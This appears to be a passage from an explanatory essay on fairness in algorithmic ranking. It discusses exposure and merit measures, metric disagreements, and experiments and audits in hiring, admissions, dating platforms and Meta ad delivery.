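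### Fairness for each person, over many rankings

All three rules compare group averages, so a ranking can satisfy them and still treat similar members of one group very differently. With the six applicants in order of relevance, the top man gets twice the exposure of the third man, although their relevance differs by only 0.02. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) treats individuals, rather than groups, as having a claim to exposure. Its rule requires a/r to be the same for everyone, where a is the attention a person receives and r is their relevance.

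A single ranking almost never gives people attention in proportion to their relevance, because the drop in attention from one place to the next doesn't depend on how close their scores are. Biega and colleagues therefore add up attention and relevance over a series of rankings and require the totals to be proportional. They express both totals as shares and measure unfairness as the sum of the gaps between each person's share of attention and share of relevance.

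Suppose a taxi app shows each customer one driver, and two drivers have 60 and 40 percent of the total relevance. If the app always picks the more relevant driver, then after ten customers that driver has had ten turns instead of six, and the other has had none instead of four. The unfairness is the sum of the two gaps, 4 + 4 = 8, and it grows with every customer. If the drivers get six and four turns instead, the unfairness is zero.

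Biega and colleagues designed a program that works one search at a time. It moves up the people whose exposure has fallen furthest below what they deserve, within a limit on how much less useful the list may become. If the limit allows no loss of usefulness, the program can only reorder people with equal scores.

They tested it on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance. When every search showed the listings in the same order, by rating, unfairness rose steadily. When the program could reorder them freely and each guest looked only at the top listing, unfairness returned almost to zero, but only about once per cycle through all the listings. Geneva had 1,728 listings, so a host there might wait through well over a thousand searches for a turn at the top. That may be tolerable for a flat available all year, but a later ranking can't compensate an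 applicant for a single vacancy, because the job will already be filled.

If every individual has equity of attention, then so does every group, because a group's totals are the sums of its members' totals. Women as a group could then complain only that the relevance scores were wrong. Biega and colleagues accept that exception and recommend equal attention, regardless of relevance, when a platform suspects that its ranking is biased and can't confidently correct it. They recommend the same for a list of election candidates, where no search query makes one candidate more relevant than another.

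People whose exposure is fair in this sense may still get too little attention to find the platform worthwhile. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) considers platforms that match people with one another, and argues that proportional exposure keeps users active only when it happens to give both popular and less popular users the amount they need.

### Can relevance stand for merit?

Under proportional exposure and equity of attention, people who merit more attention should get more, and relevance is used to measure merit. Biega later questioned this use of relevance in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, written with Aparna Balagopalan and Abigail Jacobs. They suspect that researchers chose relevance because it was convenient. It was developed for search engines to put useful results first, not to establish what people deserve.

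One difficulty is that merit can mean several things. A job seeker benefits from being seen by employers likely to hire her, while an employer benefits from seeing qualified people who will stay for years. The same applicant can score differently on each measure. Someone might also think she deserves attention for her work or effort, regardless of what either side gains. A platform's scores may also reflect its interest in keeping users on the site.

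Balagopalan and her co-authors argue that relevance scores can guide a fair allocation of exposure only if they are credible, consistent, stable, comparable and available for everyone. In their simulations, scores inferred from clicks failed on availability and comparability, because viewers click mainly on what the system has already placed near the top. An applicant on page 20 may have a low score because employers looked at her profile and rejected it, or because no employer ever looked. Giving her exposure in proportion to that score would preserve her low position in either case. The effect of these failures on measured fairness varied from one dataset to another.

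Comparability is a demanding condition, because a proportional rule depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Developers often rescale scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The six applicants' scores would become 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their order would stay the same, but the men's average relevance would be four times the women's instead of 1.04 times. With the men in the first three places, they get only 1.8 times the women's exposure, so the proportional rule would now identify the men as disadvantaged instead of the women. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, include immunity to such rescaling among thirteen properties that a measure of group fairness should ideally have.

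Merit is still relevant despite these objections. An employer has good reason to see a qualified electrician before an unqualified one, and exposure parity doesn't take qualifications into account. But a platform that defends a gap in exposure by citing a gap in relevance should be able to explain what its scores measure and why a score twice as high deserves twice the attention.

### When the system knows less about one group

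Scores that are right on average can still produce an unfair ranking. In *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, Rastogi and Joachims (2024) describe a college with 12,000 applicants and 500 places. A model estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified, and staff read applications from the highest score down.

The model has plenty of data about the 10,000 majority applicants. It gives 1,000 of them a score of 0.9 and the other 9,000 a score of 0.01. It has much less data about the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives them all 0.1. This score is correct on average, since about 200 of them are qualified, but it doesn't distinguish those 200 from the rest. Staff who work down the ranking and admit every qualified applicant they find will fill the class after about 556 applications, all from the majority, so the qualified minority applicants have no chance of admission.

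A minority applicant's score of 0.1 mostly reflects the model's lack of information about her, whereas the same score based on a lot of information would be evidence that she was probably unsuitable. Rastogi and Joachims mention students who have no advanced grades to report because their schools offer no advanced classes.

The usual exposure measures give the wrong result here. If the logarithmic weights cover the whole list of 12,000, the minority's average exposure is 0.092 and the majority's is 0.083, because 9,000 majority applicants are at the bottom. The majority is therefore the disadvantaged group by exposure parity, and also by proportional exposure, since the groups' average relevance is almost identical. The error comes from the weights, which assign exposure to the 1,001st applicant even though the staff never look that far down the list. If the first 556 places each have a weight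 of 1 and the rest have 0, the minority's exposure is zero.

Rastogi and Joachims propose to equalise the share of qualified people selected from each group. At every point in the list, the following should hold as nearly as possible:

expected qualified people so far from group A / all expected in A = expected qualified people so far from group B / all expected in B

Their program sorts each group by score, then repeatedly takes the next person from whichever group keeps these shares closest. It never changes the order within a group. At the college, staff can expect 990 qualified majority applicants and 200 qualified minority applicants, so 500 places are enough for 42 percent of the qualified applicants in each group. The table compares this with other ways of choosing which applications to read.

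| Order of reading | Applications read | Qualified majority students admitted | Qualified minority students admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 556 | 500 of 990 (51%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| In proportion to group size | 652 | 489 of 990 (49%) | 11 of 200 (5%) |
| Equal share of qualified people | 1,302 | 416 of 990 (42%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |
| Random | 5,042 | 416 of 990 (42%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |

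A quota based on group size barely helps, because staff must read ten minority applications to find one qualified student. A lottery gives both groups the same chance but wastes most of the staff's time. The proposed order is as fair between groups as the lottery and requires about a quarter of the reading, though that is still more than twice as much as sorting by score.

A majority applicant could object that staff would read 840 applications with a score of 0.1 while leaving about 538 with a score of 0.9 unread, so many strong candidates would lose to people who looked weaker on paper. But staff admit only those they judge to be qualified. The majority applicant has lost the advantage of belonging to a group the model assesses well. Whether that loss is fair depends on whether the college owes qualified people equal chances or only owes each applicant a reading in order of score. The first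 seems to better describe the purpose of admissions, at least when the college has time for the extra reading.

The extra reading also produces data about minority applicants that could later improve the model. The program treats both groups alike, so nobody has to decide beforehand which group is disadvantaged.

Rastogi and Joachims also ran simulations in which the model was much more certain about one group than the other. They added up the difference between the groups' shares at each place in the list. The total averaged 1.1 for their method, 9.2 for proportional exposure, 11.1 for quotas by group size and 15.4 for sorting by score. When the model was almost equally certain about both groups, their method made the ranking hardly less useful to the reader.

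Proportional exposure could disadvantage either group. In an example about a medical trial, 17 candidates had detailed test results and 8 did not, and each group was expected to include four eligible people. Proportional exposure gave most of the first four places to the 8 without detailed results, at the expense of the other 17. In a simulation with groups of 30 and 31, it gave most of the top places to the group the model had better information about, at the expense of the other group.

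Rastogi and Joachims make the strong assumptions that the model's scores are right on average within each group and that the staff recognise every qualified applicant without bias. Some errors in the scores are harmless. Halving every minority score, for example, would not change the order, because the method measures each group's progress against that group's own expected total. But if the model learned from the decisions of past staff who underrated minority applicants from poor districts in particular, those applicants would be near the back of their own group, and the method would leave them there because it never changes the order within a group. It also considers one characteristic at a time, so it does not protect subgroups such as older women.

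### How far the measures disagree

Researchers have proposed many other measures of fairness to groups, which *hyperFA*IR* (2025) sorts into four families. Prefix measures compare a group's share of the top 10, 20, 30 and so on with its share of the whole list. Exposure measures compare how much attention each group gets. Pairwise measures count how often each sex is ahead across all pairs of one man and one woman. Probabilistic measures compare the ranking with what a chosen random process would produce.

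The last family also requires a choice between treating each place as an independent draw and drawing from a finite pool. If a coin toss decided whether a man or a woman took each of the top three places, men would take all three one time in eight. But the pool of software applicants has only three men and three women, so each man placed leaves fewer men for the remaining places. A random shuffle therefore puts the three men on top only one time in 20. *hyperFA*IR* bases its calculations on a finite pool of this kind.

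The measures agree more than this variety suggests. In *Measuring Group Advantage*, Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021) compared measures that aim at equal treatment regardless of relevance. They assumed that a favoured group becomes steadily less common further down the list and a disfavoured group steadily more common. They proved that, in this case, the main prefix and exposure measures improve and worsen together. These and the pairwise measure also reach their ideal value at the same point, so a company that removed the gap by one measure would remove it by the rest. In simulations, the pairwise measure also moved with the others.

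Real rankings don't always meet the assumption. Kuhlman and colleagues tested it on 15 weeks of expert rankings of American football quarterbacks, grouped by the conference their teams played in, and found that 10 of the weeks probably met it. Yang and Stoyanovich's list of ten people violates the assumption because one woman is in first place and most of the other women are near the bottom. This is why average rank and exposure gave different answers about which group was worse off.

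Measures can show the same group at a disadvantage but differ on how severe it is. Kuhlman and colleagues simulated rankings in which a group of 20 percent was entirely at the bottom. The pairwise measure gave its worst possible score, but most of the others gave only about half of their worst possible scores. They recommend the pairwise measure for assessing unfairness, especially towards a minority. This is sensible advice for measuring how completely one group is below another, but it is less helpful if viewers read only the first few places, because the pairwise measure counts a swap at the bottom the same as a swap at the top.

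Schumacher and colleagues tested eleven measures and found that most had only a few of the thirteen desirable properties. Some don't show which group is worse off. The prefix measures they examined use the size of a gap without its direction. If women are half of the applicants, the gap is 50 percentage points whether they take none of the top three places or all of them. An auditor using such a measure can tell that a ranking is uneven, but has to look at the list to find out which group it disadvantages.

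None of the plotted measures kept the same scale when list length or group size changed. With three men ranked above three women, the women's average exposure is 0.55 of the men's. With 100 men above 100 women, it is 0.66, although every woman is still below every man. A platform's fairness score could therefore improve just because its lists got longer.

Group size matters in a similar way. If two women come last in a list of ten, their average exposure is 0.20 below the men's. If they come first, it is 0.45 above. A measure based on this difference is more than twice as large when a ranking puts a small minority first as when it puts one last.

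*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), which concerns machine learning in general, proposes an index of how far fairness measures conflict. One part of the index compares how two measures rank the groups from best to worst treated. This part is 0 if both measures rank men and women in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, as exposure parity and proportional exposure do in the bottom row of the earlier table. The other part compares the measures' numerical values. The index weights the two parts equally, and the paper doesn't test other weights. An auditor can use the index to see when a verdict depends on the choice of measure, but not to decide which measure to trust.

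Another approach is to run several tests together. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* changes the demographic details in applications, counts how many applicants stay on the shortlist, and applies the four-fifths ratio to that count. It also compares equally qualified people within the shortlist. Passing every test is more reassuring than passing one, but someone must still decide what to do when the results conflict.

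Exposure measures can also miss harm within groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that these measures account for people's group membership but not their true skill, so it also counts how often a ranking puts two people in the wrong order by skill. One method designed for fairness brought the two groups level but made more ordering mistakes within each group. A skilled woman could then lose her place to a less skilled woman while the exposure figures for women improved.

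### Which rankings people judge fair

If researchers can't agree on a measure, they might ask the public. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) showed 480 people in the United States how a fictional committee had ranked eight students for scholarships. First place was worth $8,000, and each lower place $1,000 less. Participants saw the students' grades and groups, which were either Black and white or, to remove the associations of race, purple and yellow. They rated the fairness of seven rankings on a scale from 1 to 6.

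The researchers chose rankings on which a prefix measure and a pairwise measure agreed or disagreed. Participants mostly preferred whichever order followed the grades. With two groups of four, they favoured the grade order even when it put one whole group above the other, giving the higher group $26,000 and the lower group $10,000. Both measures scored that order as completely unfair. In some versions, all eight grades were between 90 and 100, so participants accepted a large difference in rewards for a small difference in scores, the kind of result that had troubled Singh and Joachims.

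Participants preferred the prefix measure's rankings to the pairwise measure's, but this only weakly supports the prefix measure, because its rankings usually stayed closer to the grades. In their comments, many objected to any departure from merit. Others accepted that a committee might consider students' social and economic circumstances, but wanted it to say so openly. Participants also tended to find the rankings fairer when the students' grades were similar, which suggests they cared about the size of a grade difference as well as the order.

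In two comparisons, participants were more accepting of a ranking when it helped the Black students. In the first, six students of one race had better grades than two of the other, and the committee followed the grades. Ninety-two percent of participants rated this as fair when the six were Black, and 70 percent when they were white. In the second, two students had the best grades and the committee moved them down among six others. Five percent approved when the two were Black, and 18 percent when they were white. No other comparison by race showed a significant difference, and only 40 people judged each version.

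The experiment's design probably encouraged people to think about merit. The instructions described the awards as merit scholarships, and listing the grades made it easy to see when a ranking departed from grade order. Participants also had no reason to doubt the grades. They were not asked to judge a ranking like the college's, in which an excellent applicant may score 0.1 because the model has too little information about her.

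## Does more exposure lead to better outcomes?

In ranking B, one of the three orders of eight equally suitable applicants, women have an average exposure of 0.53 and men 0.46. Suppose employers choose a woman 10 percent of the time when they look at one, and a man 20 percent of the time. A woman's chance of selection is then 0.53 × 0.1, or 0.053, and a man's is 0.46 × 0.2, or 0.092. Women therefore have much worse outcomes than men despite having more exposure.

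No reordering would fully close that gap. With all four women ranked above all four men, women's exposure would be 0.64 and men's 0.35, but women's chance of selection (0.064) would still be below men's (0.070). The experiment with sponsored places on a freelancing platform showed that a higher place raises a person's chance of getting work, but not that a given place helps everyone equally.

### The TaskRabbit experiment

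*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested whether a fairer ranking gets more women hired. It used three lists of ten people from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with no women in the top three.

They then paid 1,079 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to act as employers. Each participant hired for three jobs: helping someone move house, staffing an event and shopping. They saw a different list for each job and picked four candidates in order of preference, based on gender, completed tasks, positive reviews and reliability.

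The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see TaskRabbit's own order, a random order, or a "fair" order from an algorithm called Det-Greedy, which keeps each group near a target share at every point in the list. The target for women was 42 percent, their share of TaskRabbit's workers, which put the three women in places 2, 4 and 6. With the usual exposure weights, women's average exposure in TaskRabbit's order was between 0.30 and 0.35, compared with 0.50 to 0.52 for men. In the fair order, the average was 0.47 for women and 0.45 for men.

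| Women's share of choices | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

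For moving jobs, the fair order nearly tripled women's share of first choices. About two-thirds of that gain came from dropping TaskRabbit's order, since a random order already raised the share from 10.3 to 22.0 percent. Over all four choices, the fair order raised women's share by only about 5 percentage points. People with four picks often chose the women anyway, so the order mainly affected who was chosen first. The order would therefore matter much more to candidates competing for a single vacancy than to those competing for four interviews.

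The lists differed greatly, which these averages don't show. In one, the men had completed an average of about 300 tasks each and the women about 60. In another, nobody had completed more than ten, and the women's records were at least as good as the men's. The table compares these two lists for moving jobs. It uses shares of all four choices to calculate each person's average chance of selection.

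| List and order | Women's exposure | Men's exposure | Each woman's chance | Each man's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced men, fair order | 0.47 | 0.45 | 25% | 47% |
| Similar experience, TaskRabbit's order | 0.32 | 0.51 | 55% | 33% |

In both rows, the group with more exposure was less likely to be selected. The participants may not have been prejudiced, because experience is a sensible thing to look for in a mover. But in both cases, an auditor who measured only exposure would have picked the wrong group as the one less likely to get work.

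### When men are the minority

Sühr and colleagues repeated the experiment with the gender labels swapped, to separate the effect of gender from that of being in the minority. The records and places stayed the same, but each list now had seven women and three men.

| Minority's share of all four choices, fair order | Women in the minority | Men in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 28.5% | 30.9% |
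| Event staffing | 32.4% | 27.6% |
| Shopping | 32.9% | 28.7% |

The minority made up 30 percent of every list. Women received more than that share of participants' choices for event staffing and shopping, and men did for moving. The clearest comparison comes from the list in which the minority had much less experience. When that list was in the fair order, participants hiring movers gave the three less experienced candidates 18.4 percent of their choices when they were women, and 23.3 percent when the same three were men.

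The fair order itself did not significantly favour either sex. It raised each minority's share of the four choices by similar amounts, between 2 and 5 percentage points. Participants' existing preferences, however, differed between jobs. A ranking rule that automatically promotes whichever sex is scarcer would help men applying to be movers, whom employers already prefer, as much as it helps women.

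### What the design leaves open

Participants earned 85 cents and did not hire anyone. The researchers chose lists with women near the bottom, to leave room for improvement, so the gains are not typical of TaskRabbit searches. All ten candidates fitted on one page without scrolling, which probably made a low rank less of a disadvantage than it is on a real site. On the other hand, participants were told that an algorithm had ranked the candidates using their full résumés, which may have made them trust the order more.

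Participants' choices for one job may also have affected their choices for the next. Some wrote that they had favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in another. In a sample of 100 long comments, about 12 percent described deliberately trying to balance men and women. This may explain why the fair order sometimes did not raise women's share of the choices. For example, when the women on the list had good records, participants hiring event staff already gave them 49.2 percent of the four choices in TaskRabbit's order, compared with 46.9 percent in the fair order.

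### Later experiments on shortlisting

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in Europe with ethnicity instead of gender (*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*). They recruited 142 people online to shortlist one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20, for ten jobs such as driver and project manager. Half the fictional candidates had European names and half had names from countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Turkey. They designed both groups to be equally qualified.

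One ranking sorted candidates by other people's ratings of their fitness for the job, which gave the two groups nearly equal exposure. Participants were still 12 percent less likely to shortlist a non-European candidate than a European one. A ranking that pushed Europeans towards the top widened the gap to 22 percent. One that pushed non-Europeans towards the top reduced the gap to 1 percent but did not reverse it. Non-European candidates therefore needed much more exposure than Europeans to be shortlisted at nearly the same rate, and under exposure parity that extra exposure would count as unfair to Europeans.

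The difference was larger in tasks where participants relied heavily on the order. In those tasks, the ranking that favoured Europeans made non-Europeans 41 percent less likely to make the shortlist, while the opposite ranking made them 2 percent less likely. In tasks where participants looked further down the list, the choice of ranking made little difference. People looked further when the candidates were similar and when they could read full profiles without clicking. Exposure formulas with fixed weights don't account for this, because they give tenth place the same value in every task.

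The disadvantage also fell on only part of the non-European group. Participants shortlisted 18 percent of the non-European candidates whose schools and employers were European, about the same as the 17 percent for Europeans. They shortlisted 12 percent of recent migrants, whose schools and employers were foreign. The migrants' profiles also used less common terms for the same skills, which had already lowered their ratings among people who couldn't see names or organisations. The experiment can't separate the effect of wording on the gap from the effect of foreignness.

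Most of these participants were not recruiters, and the researchers used cruder rankings than a real fairness algorithm would produce. The researchers also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience. Several thought a foreign candidate might struggle with the language or local rules, and four looked for candidates who already lived near the job, concerns that a higher ranking does not address.

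### Outcomes can also narrow a gap

Evidence from real recruiters in Denmark suggests the opposite. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches at Jobindex, a job portal whose software recommends candidates to its recruiters. They calculated how likely women in the CV database were to reach each stage of a search, relative to men. The ratios below are for the 37,070 searches in which recruiters looked at the recommendations.

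| Women's rate divided by men's | Seen | Clicked | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Recommended candidates only | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Women were less likely than men to be seen, but the gap shrank at each step. Among recommended candidates whom a recruiter had seen, women were about 1.2 times as likely as men to receive a message. If an auditor applied the four-fifths rule to the whole search, the search would fail for women at exposure but pass at contact.

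Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so a preference for women is not the obvious explanation. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices. Another possibility is that the software underrates women, so the women who reach the list are stronger on average than the men on it. The software may have learned to do this from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

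The comparison covers everyone with a CV online, whether or not they suited the job, so it can't show that recruiters saw too few qualified women. Contact is also an early outcome. Only about 15 percent of the candidates replied positively, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired.

A disadvantage may appear only after hiring. *Unmasking Hiring Bias* (2025) combines an experiment with data from Freelancer.com. In the experiment, people who chose between profiles of similar quality showed no significant gender bias. But on the website, women were more likely than men to receive less than five stars for their work. This may mean that clients judge women more harshly, although ratings alone can't rule out differences in the jobs or the work. Where ratings affect rank, a lower rating would reduce a woman's exposure the next time.

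Even live trials may not test whether more exposure leads to better outcomes. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a four-week experiment on a job-matching platform that gave more exposure to users who seemed likely to leave. The researchers estimated the effect on how many users left, but did not establish whether the promoted users got more messages from recruiters or more matches. A platform could keep users hopeful and stop them from leaving without helping them find work.

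### Equally suitable, equally visible, chosen less often

Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, describe what happens when viewers see two groups equally often but underrate one of them. They call this group membership bias and model it with one number:

how suitable a person appears = β × how suitable the person is

β is 1 for the group that viewers judge correctly and lower for the other group. If β is 0.6, viewers click on members of the second group 60 percent as often as on equally suitable members of the first.

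This does more damage when a ranking system learns from clicks. Suppose two men and two women are equally suited to an engineering job, and β is 0.6 for the women. At equal exposure, the women get 60 percent as many clicks as the men, so the system estimates that they are 60 percent as relevant. If it follows the proportional rule, it will cut their exposure to 60 percent of the men's, and their clicks will fall to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent of the men's. The platform could report perfect fairness by its own measure even though its rule had made the women worse off.

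The remedy is to divide the women's scores by β, but a platform can't observe β directly. It can measure the effect of position by moving a person up or down the ranking, but it has no equivalent way to measure the effect of gender, because it can't change a real candidate's sex. Sühr and colleagues could swap the gender labels because the employers in their study weren't making real hires.

Vardasbi and colleagues therefore assume that the two groups are equally suitable overall, and choose the β that makes their corrected scores most alike. The assumption applies across many pooled searches, so one group can still be better suited to a particular job. They tested the method by adding a known bias of 0.6 to records of exams, films, academic papers and web searches, and the estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.65. The method failed on a dataset where one group was only about 0.3 times as relevant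 as the other. The correction thus depends on the assumption of equal suitability, which the two sides of a discrimination case often dispute.

Corrected scores don't change what employers think. In the engineering example, they would restore the women to equal exposure, but employers would still click on them only 60 percent as often as on the men. To give the women equal clicks, the platform would have to give them about 1.67 times the men's exposure (1/0.6). The men could object that they are losing exposure because of employers' prejudice. But if exposure is meant to give people a fair chance of work, equal exposure hasn't achieved that.

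The idea also works only if there is a correct answer about who is suitable. Vardasbi and colleagues apply it to job applicants and students but not to the search for a roommate, where relevance depends on personal taste. Dating apps have the same problem. The Dutch institute in the Breeze case accepted that members may prefer partners of a certain ethnicity, so a low β there may reflect a preference the app has to respect.

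### The value of a view changes with time

Equal exposure can produce unequal results even when viewers are unbiased, because the value of exposure depends on when it happens. A restaurant gains more from being seen at dinner time than in mid-afternoon, and a news story is worth most when it is new. In *Beyond Exposure*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use "income" to mean what a provider gains from being ranked, which can include orders and other benefits as well as money. They calculate it as exposure multiplied by the value of a unit of exposure at that time. Their fairness rule requires each provider's total income, rather than its total exposure, to be proportional to its relevance.

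A food app might list two equally relevant restaurants, putting one first every afternoon, when each viewer brings in 10 pence on average, and the other first every evening, when each viewer brings in 50 pence. After 1,000 viewers each, their exposure is equal, but the afternoon restaurant has earned £100 and the evening one £500. If they swapped times every other day, their income would even out too.

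The researchers designed a program that tracks each provider's income and favours those who have fallen behind. In simulations, it distributed income more fairly than older methods they had adapted to the same goal. The simulations combined relevance scores from standard search datasets with values over time from unrelated advertising and shopping records, and assumed that the platform knows what each view is worth. The results show that the program can make income fairer under these simulated conditions, but not that it would do so for real providers.

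Income has the same problem as clicks when customers are prejudiced. If diners avoid a restaurant because of its owner's ethnicity, each view earns the owner less, and the income rule would give the restaurant more views to compensate.

### When contact is unwelcome

All these measures count exposure as a benefit, even if it is worth more to some people than to others. In *Signed Exposure*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) consider a case where exposure can be a nuisance. A member of a dating platform might let an AI agent start conversations on their behalf. The platform ranks the other members and decides whom the agent will contact. Some of the people it contacts will be pleased, but others will feel pestered.

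The researchers used a survey in which 2,499 active users of a dating platform reported how willing they were to engage with another person's agent. On average, women were 0.3 standard deviations less willing than men, though the groups overlapped a great deal. From the answers, they estimated each user's probability of welcoming contact and calculated what would happen under several policies.

| Share of users contacted | Women's exposure relative to men's, with no fairness rule | Women's exposure relative to men's, with equal unwanted contact | Women's unwanted contact relative to men's, with equal exposure |
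|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.13 |

With no fairness rule, the platform contacts the most willing users. If it contacts a tenth of all users, women get 0.54 times as much exposure as men, but also less unwanted contact. Judged by exposure parity, women are the disadvantaged group. If the platform corrects this by contacting women and men at equal rates, women get 1.69 times as much unwanted contact as men.

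Leshchikova and colleagues prove that, when the platform contacts the most willing members of each group, this conflict is almost unavoidable. Let t be the share of a group that the platform contacts, and m(t) the average willingness of those people. The unwanted contact per member of the group is then

t × (1 − m(t))

If exposure is equal, t is the same for both sexes, so unwanted contact is equal only if m(t) is also the same. This means that the most willing tenth of women must be exactly as willing as the most willing tenth of men. If the women are less willing, they get more unwanted contact. Contacting more people always adds unwanted contact because the platform has to move on to less willing users. So the only way to equalise unwanted contact is to contact fewer women and more men, which makes exposure unequal.

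Suppose a platform has 1,000 women and 1,000 men and contacts 100 of each. If 34 of the women and 20 of the men would rather have been left alone, the women get 1.7 times as much unwanted contact as the men. The platform might equalise this by contacting 82 women and 118 men, with 25 unwilling people in each group. But the number of women who get a welcome message would then fall from 66 to 57, while the number of men who do would rise from 80 to 93. Equalising unwanted contact spares some women messages they don't want, but it also means fewer women get messages they do want, so it isn't obviously the better rule for women as a group.

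When the platform contacts a tenth of its users, equal exposure lowers the share of contacts that are welcome by only 2.3 percent compared with no fairness rule. The researchers conclude that the platform's main choice is between two kinds of fairness rather than between fairness and efficiency.

Inaccurate scores can make a rise in exposure a misleading sign of progress towards parity. When the researchers doubled the random error in women's scores in a simulation based on the survey, women's exposure rose from 0.62 to 0.90 times men's. The additional women had high scores by mistake, and women's unwanted contact rose from 0.73 to 1.61 times men's. In the actual survey, the scores were about equally precise for both sexes.

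The survey recorded what people said they would welcome, and no agent contacted any of them. It covered one platform and compared only women with men. Two of the four researchers work for the company Fleamily, and the other two are at the University of Notre Dame. The four also produced the survey data, which are public, so others can check the calculations. The researchers say that a platform must honour explicit refusals before it applies any fairness rule. If a platform asked members whether they wanted to hear from agents, and contacted only those who said yes, much of the conflict would disappear.

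### More advertisements for a worse college

People can recognise unwanted messages as an annoyance, but an advertisement for a poor course can do more harm to someone who welcomes it. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested whether Meta's system shows such advertisements to Black and white Americans at different rates.

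The researchers paired for-profit colleges, which have disproportionately recruited Black students, with public universities that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. They ran advertisements for both schools in each pair during the same 24 hours, with the same $50 budget and the same target audience of equal numbers of Black and white people. Other influences on delivery, such as who was online or what other advertisers were paying, should have affected both advertisements alike. A difference in the racial mix of the people who saw them would therefore suggest that Meta's algorithm caused it.

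Meta doesn't report viewers' race, but it reports the region where each person saw an advertisement. The researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build an audience of Black people from some regions and white people from others, so they could tell a viewer's race from the region. They repeated each test with the regions swapped, in case location itself made a difference.

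In all six tests with plain images and wording, Black people made up a larger share of the for-profit college's audience than of the public university's, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The gap grew when the researchers used ads in the colleges' own style, with students' faces. For example, the gap between Strayer University and Colorado State University was 7 percentage points in one test with plain ads and 11 points in a test with realistic ones.

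They also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black people made up 52 percent of the audience for DeVry University and 44 percent for Colorado State. The gap was in the same direction for all three and significant for two.

Imana and colleagues conclude that Black users are the disadvantaged group, because the algorithm steers them towards the worse college and away from the better one. They base this on research which found that students at for-profit colleges such as DeVry default on loans more often, and have lower earnings and employment, than comparable students elsewhere. An auditor who counted every advertisement as an opportunity would reach the opposite conclusion, because white users are shown DeVry's advertisements less often.

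The audit measured only who saw the advertisements, not whether they went on to enroll, borrow money or find a job. Some people may do well at a for-profit college. The colleges also differ in more than quality. The researchers acknowledge that a college might be more relevant to one group because its members know the name or have ties to former students, and they could not fully rule this out.

By then, Meta had introduced a system to reduce such differences in advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, after a settlement with the US Justice Department. The system did not cover education.

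## Can a fairness rule leave the group it protects worse off?

Some rules close a gap between groups without making anyone better off. An analyst who measures welfare therefore asks whether anyone gains when a gap closes. The analyst also asks what each outcome is worth to the person who receives it, as the auditors did with the college advertisements.

### The value of an outcome

In ranking B, employers chose men more readily than women, so a woman's chance of selection was 0.053 and a man's was 0.092. Suppose a job is worth 1 unit of welfare to a man and 2 to a woman, perhaps because the women have fewer other offers. Although women are selected less often, a woman's expected welfare gain is then 0.106 (0.053 × 2), which is more than a man's 0.092 (0.092 × 1).

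The women gain more but may still be worse off overall, because each gain adds to what a person already had. If the men have savings and decent jobs, they might start at 3.0 and the women at 1.0. They would then end at 3.092 and 1.106. A job may be worth more to the women because they are worse off without one, but that also means they lose more when they miss out on one. At the men's selection rate, a woman would gain 0.184, so the gap in selection reduces her gain by 0.078, twice what a man would lose from the same gap.

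Moving women up the list would not change total welfare in this example. A unit of exposure gives a woman a 0.1 chance of a job worth 2 and a man a 0.2 chance of a job worth 1, so its expected value is 0.2 for either. A utilitarian would therefore be indifferent between the possible orders, but someone who gives priority to the worse off would put the women first.

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) offers a way to expose such priorities. It shows that any set of decisions is the best possible one under some set of weights on people's welfare, where each person's weight is inversely proportional to what they would gain from a little more of the good. If extra exposure were worth twice as much to women as to men, a platform that left the ranking alone would in effect be giving a woman's welfare half the weight of a man's. The value of exposure is hard to measure,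 though, because platforms can count jobs but can't observe how much a job matters to the person who gets it.

### A stricter rule that helps neither group

Suppose a bank scores 100 men and 100 women and lends to the 60 men and 50 women above a cutoff. A new rule allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the two groups' lending rates. The bank expects to make very little on the 15 men and 8 women just above the cutoff, so it raises the cutoff past them and now lends to 45 men and 42 women. The gap has fallen from 10 points to 3, but both groups get fewer loans and the bank earns slightly less. Lowering the cutoff would have helped both groups, but it would have narrowed the gap only if more women than men were just below the cutoff.

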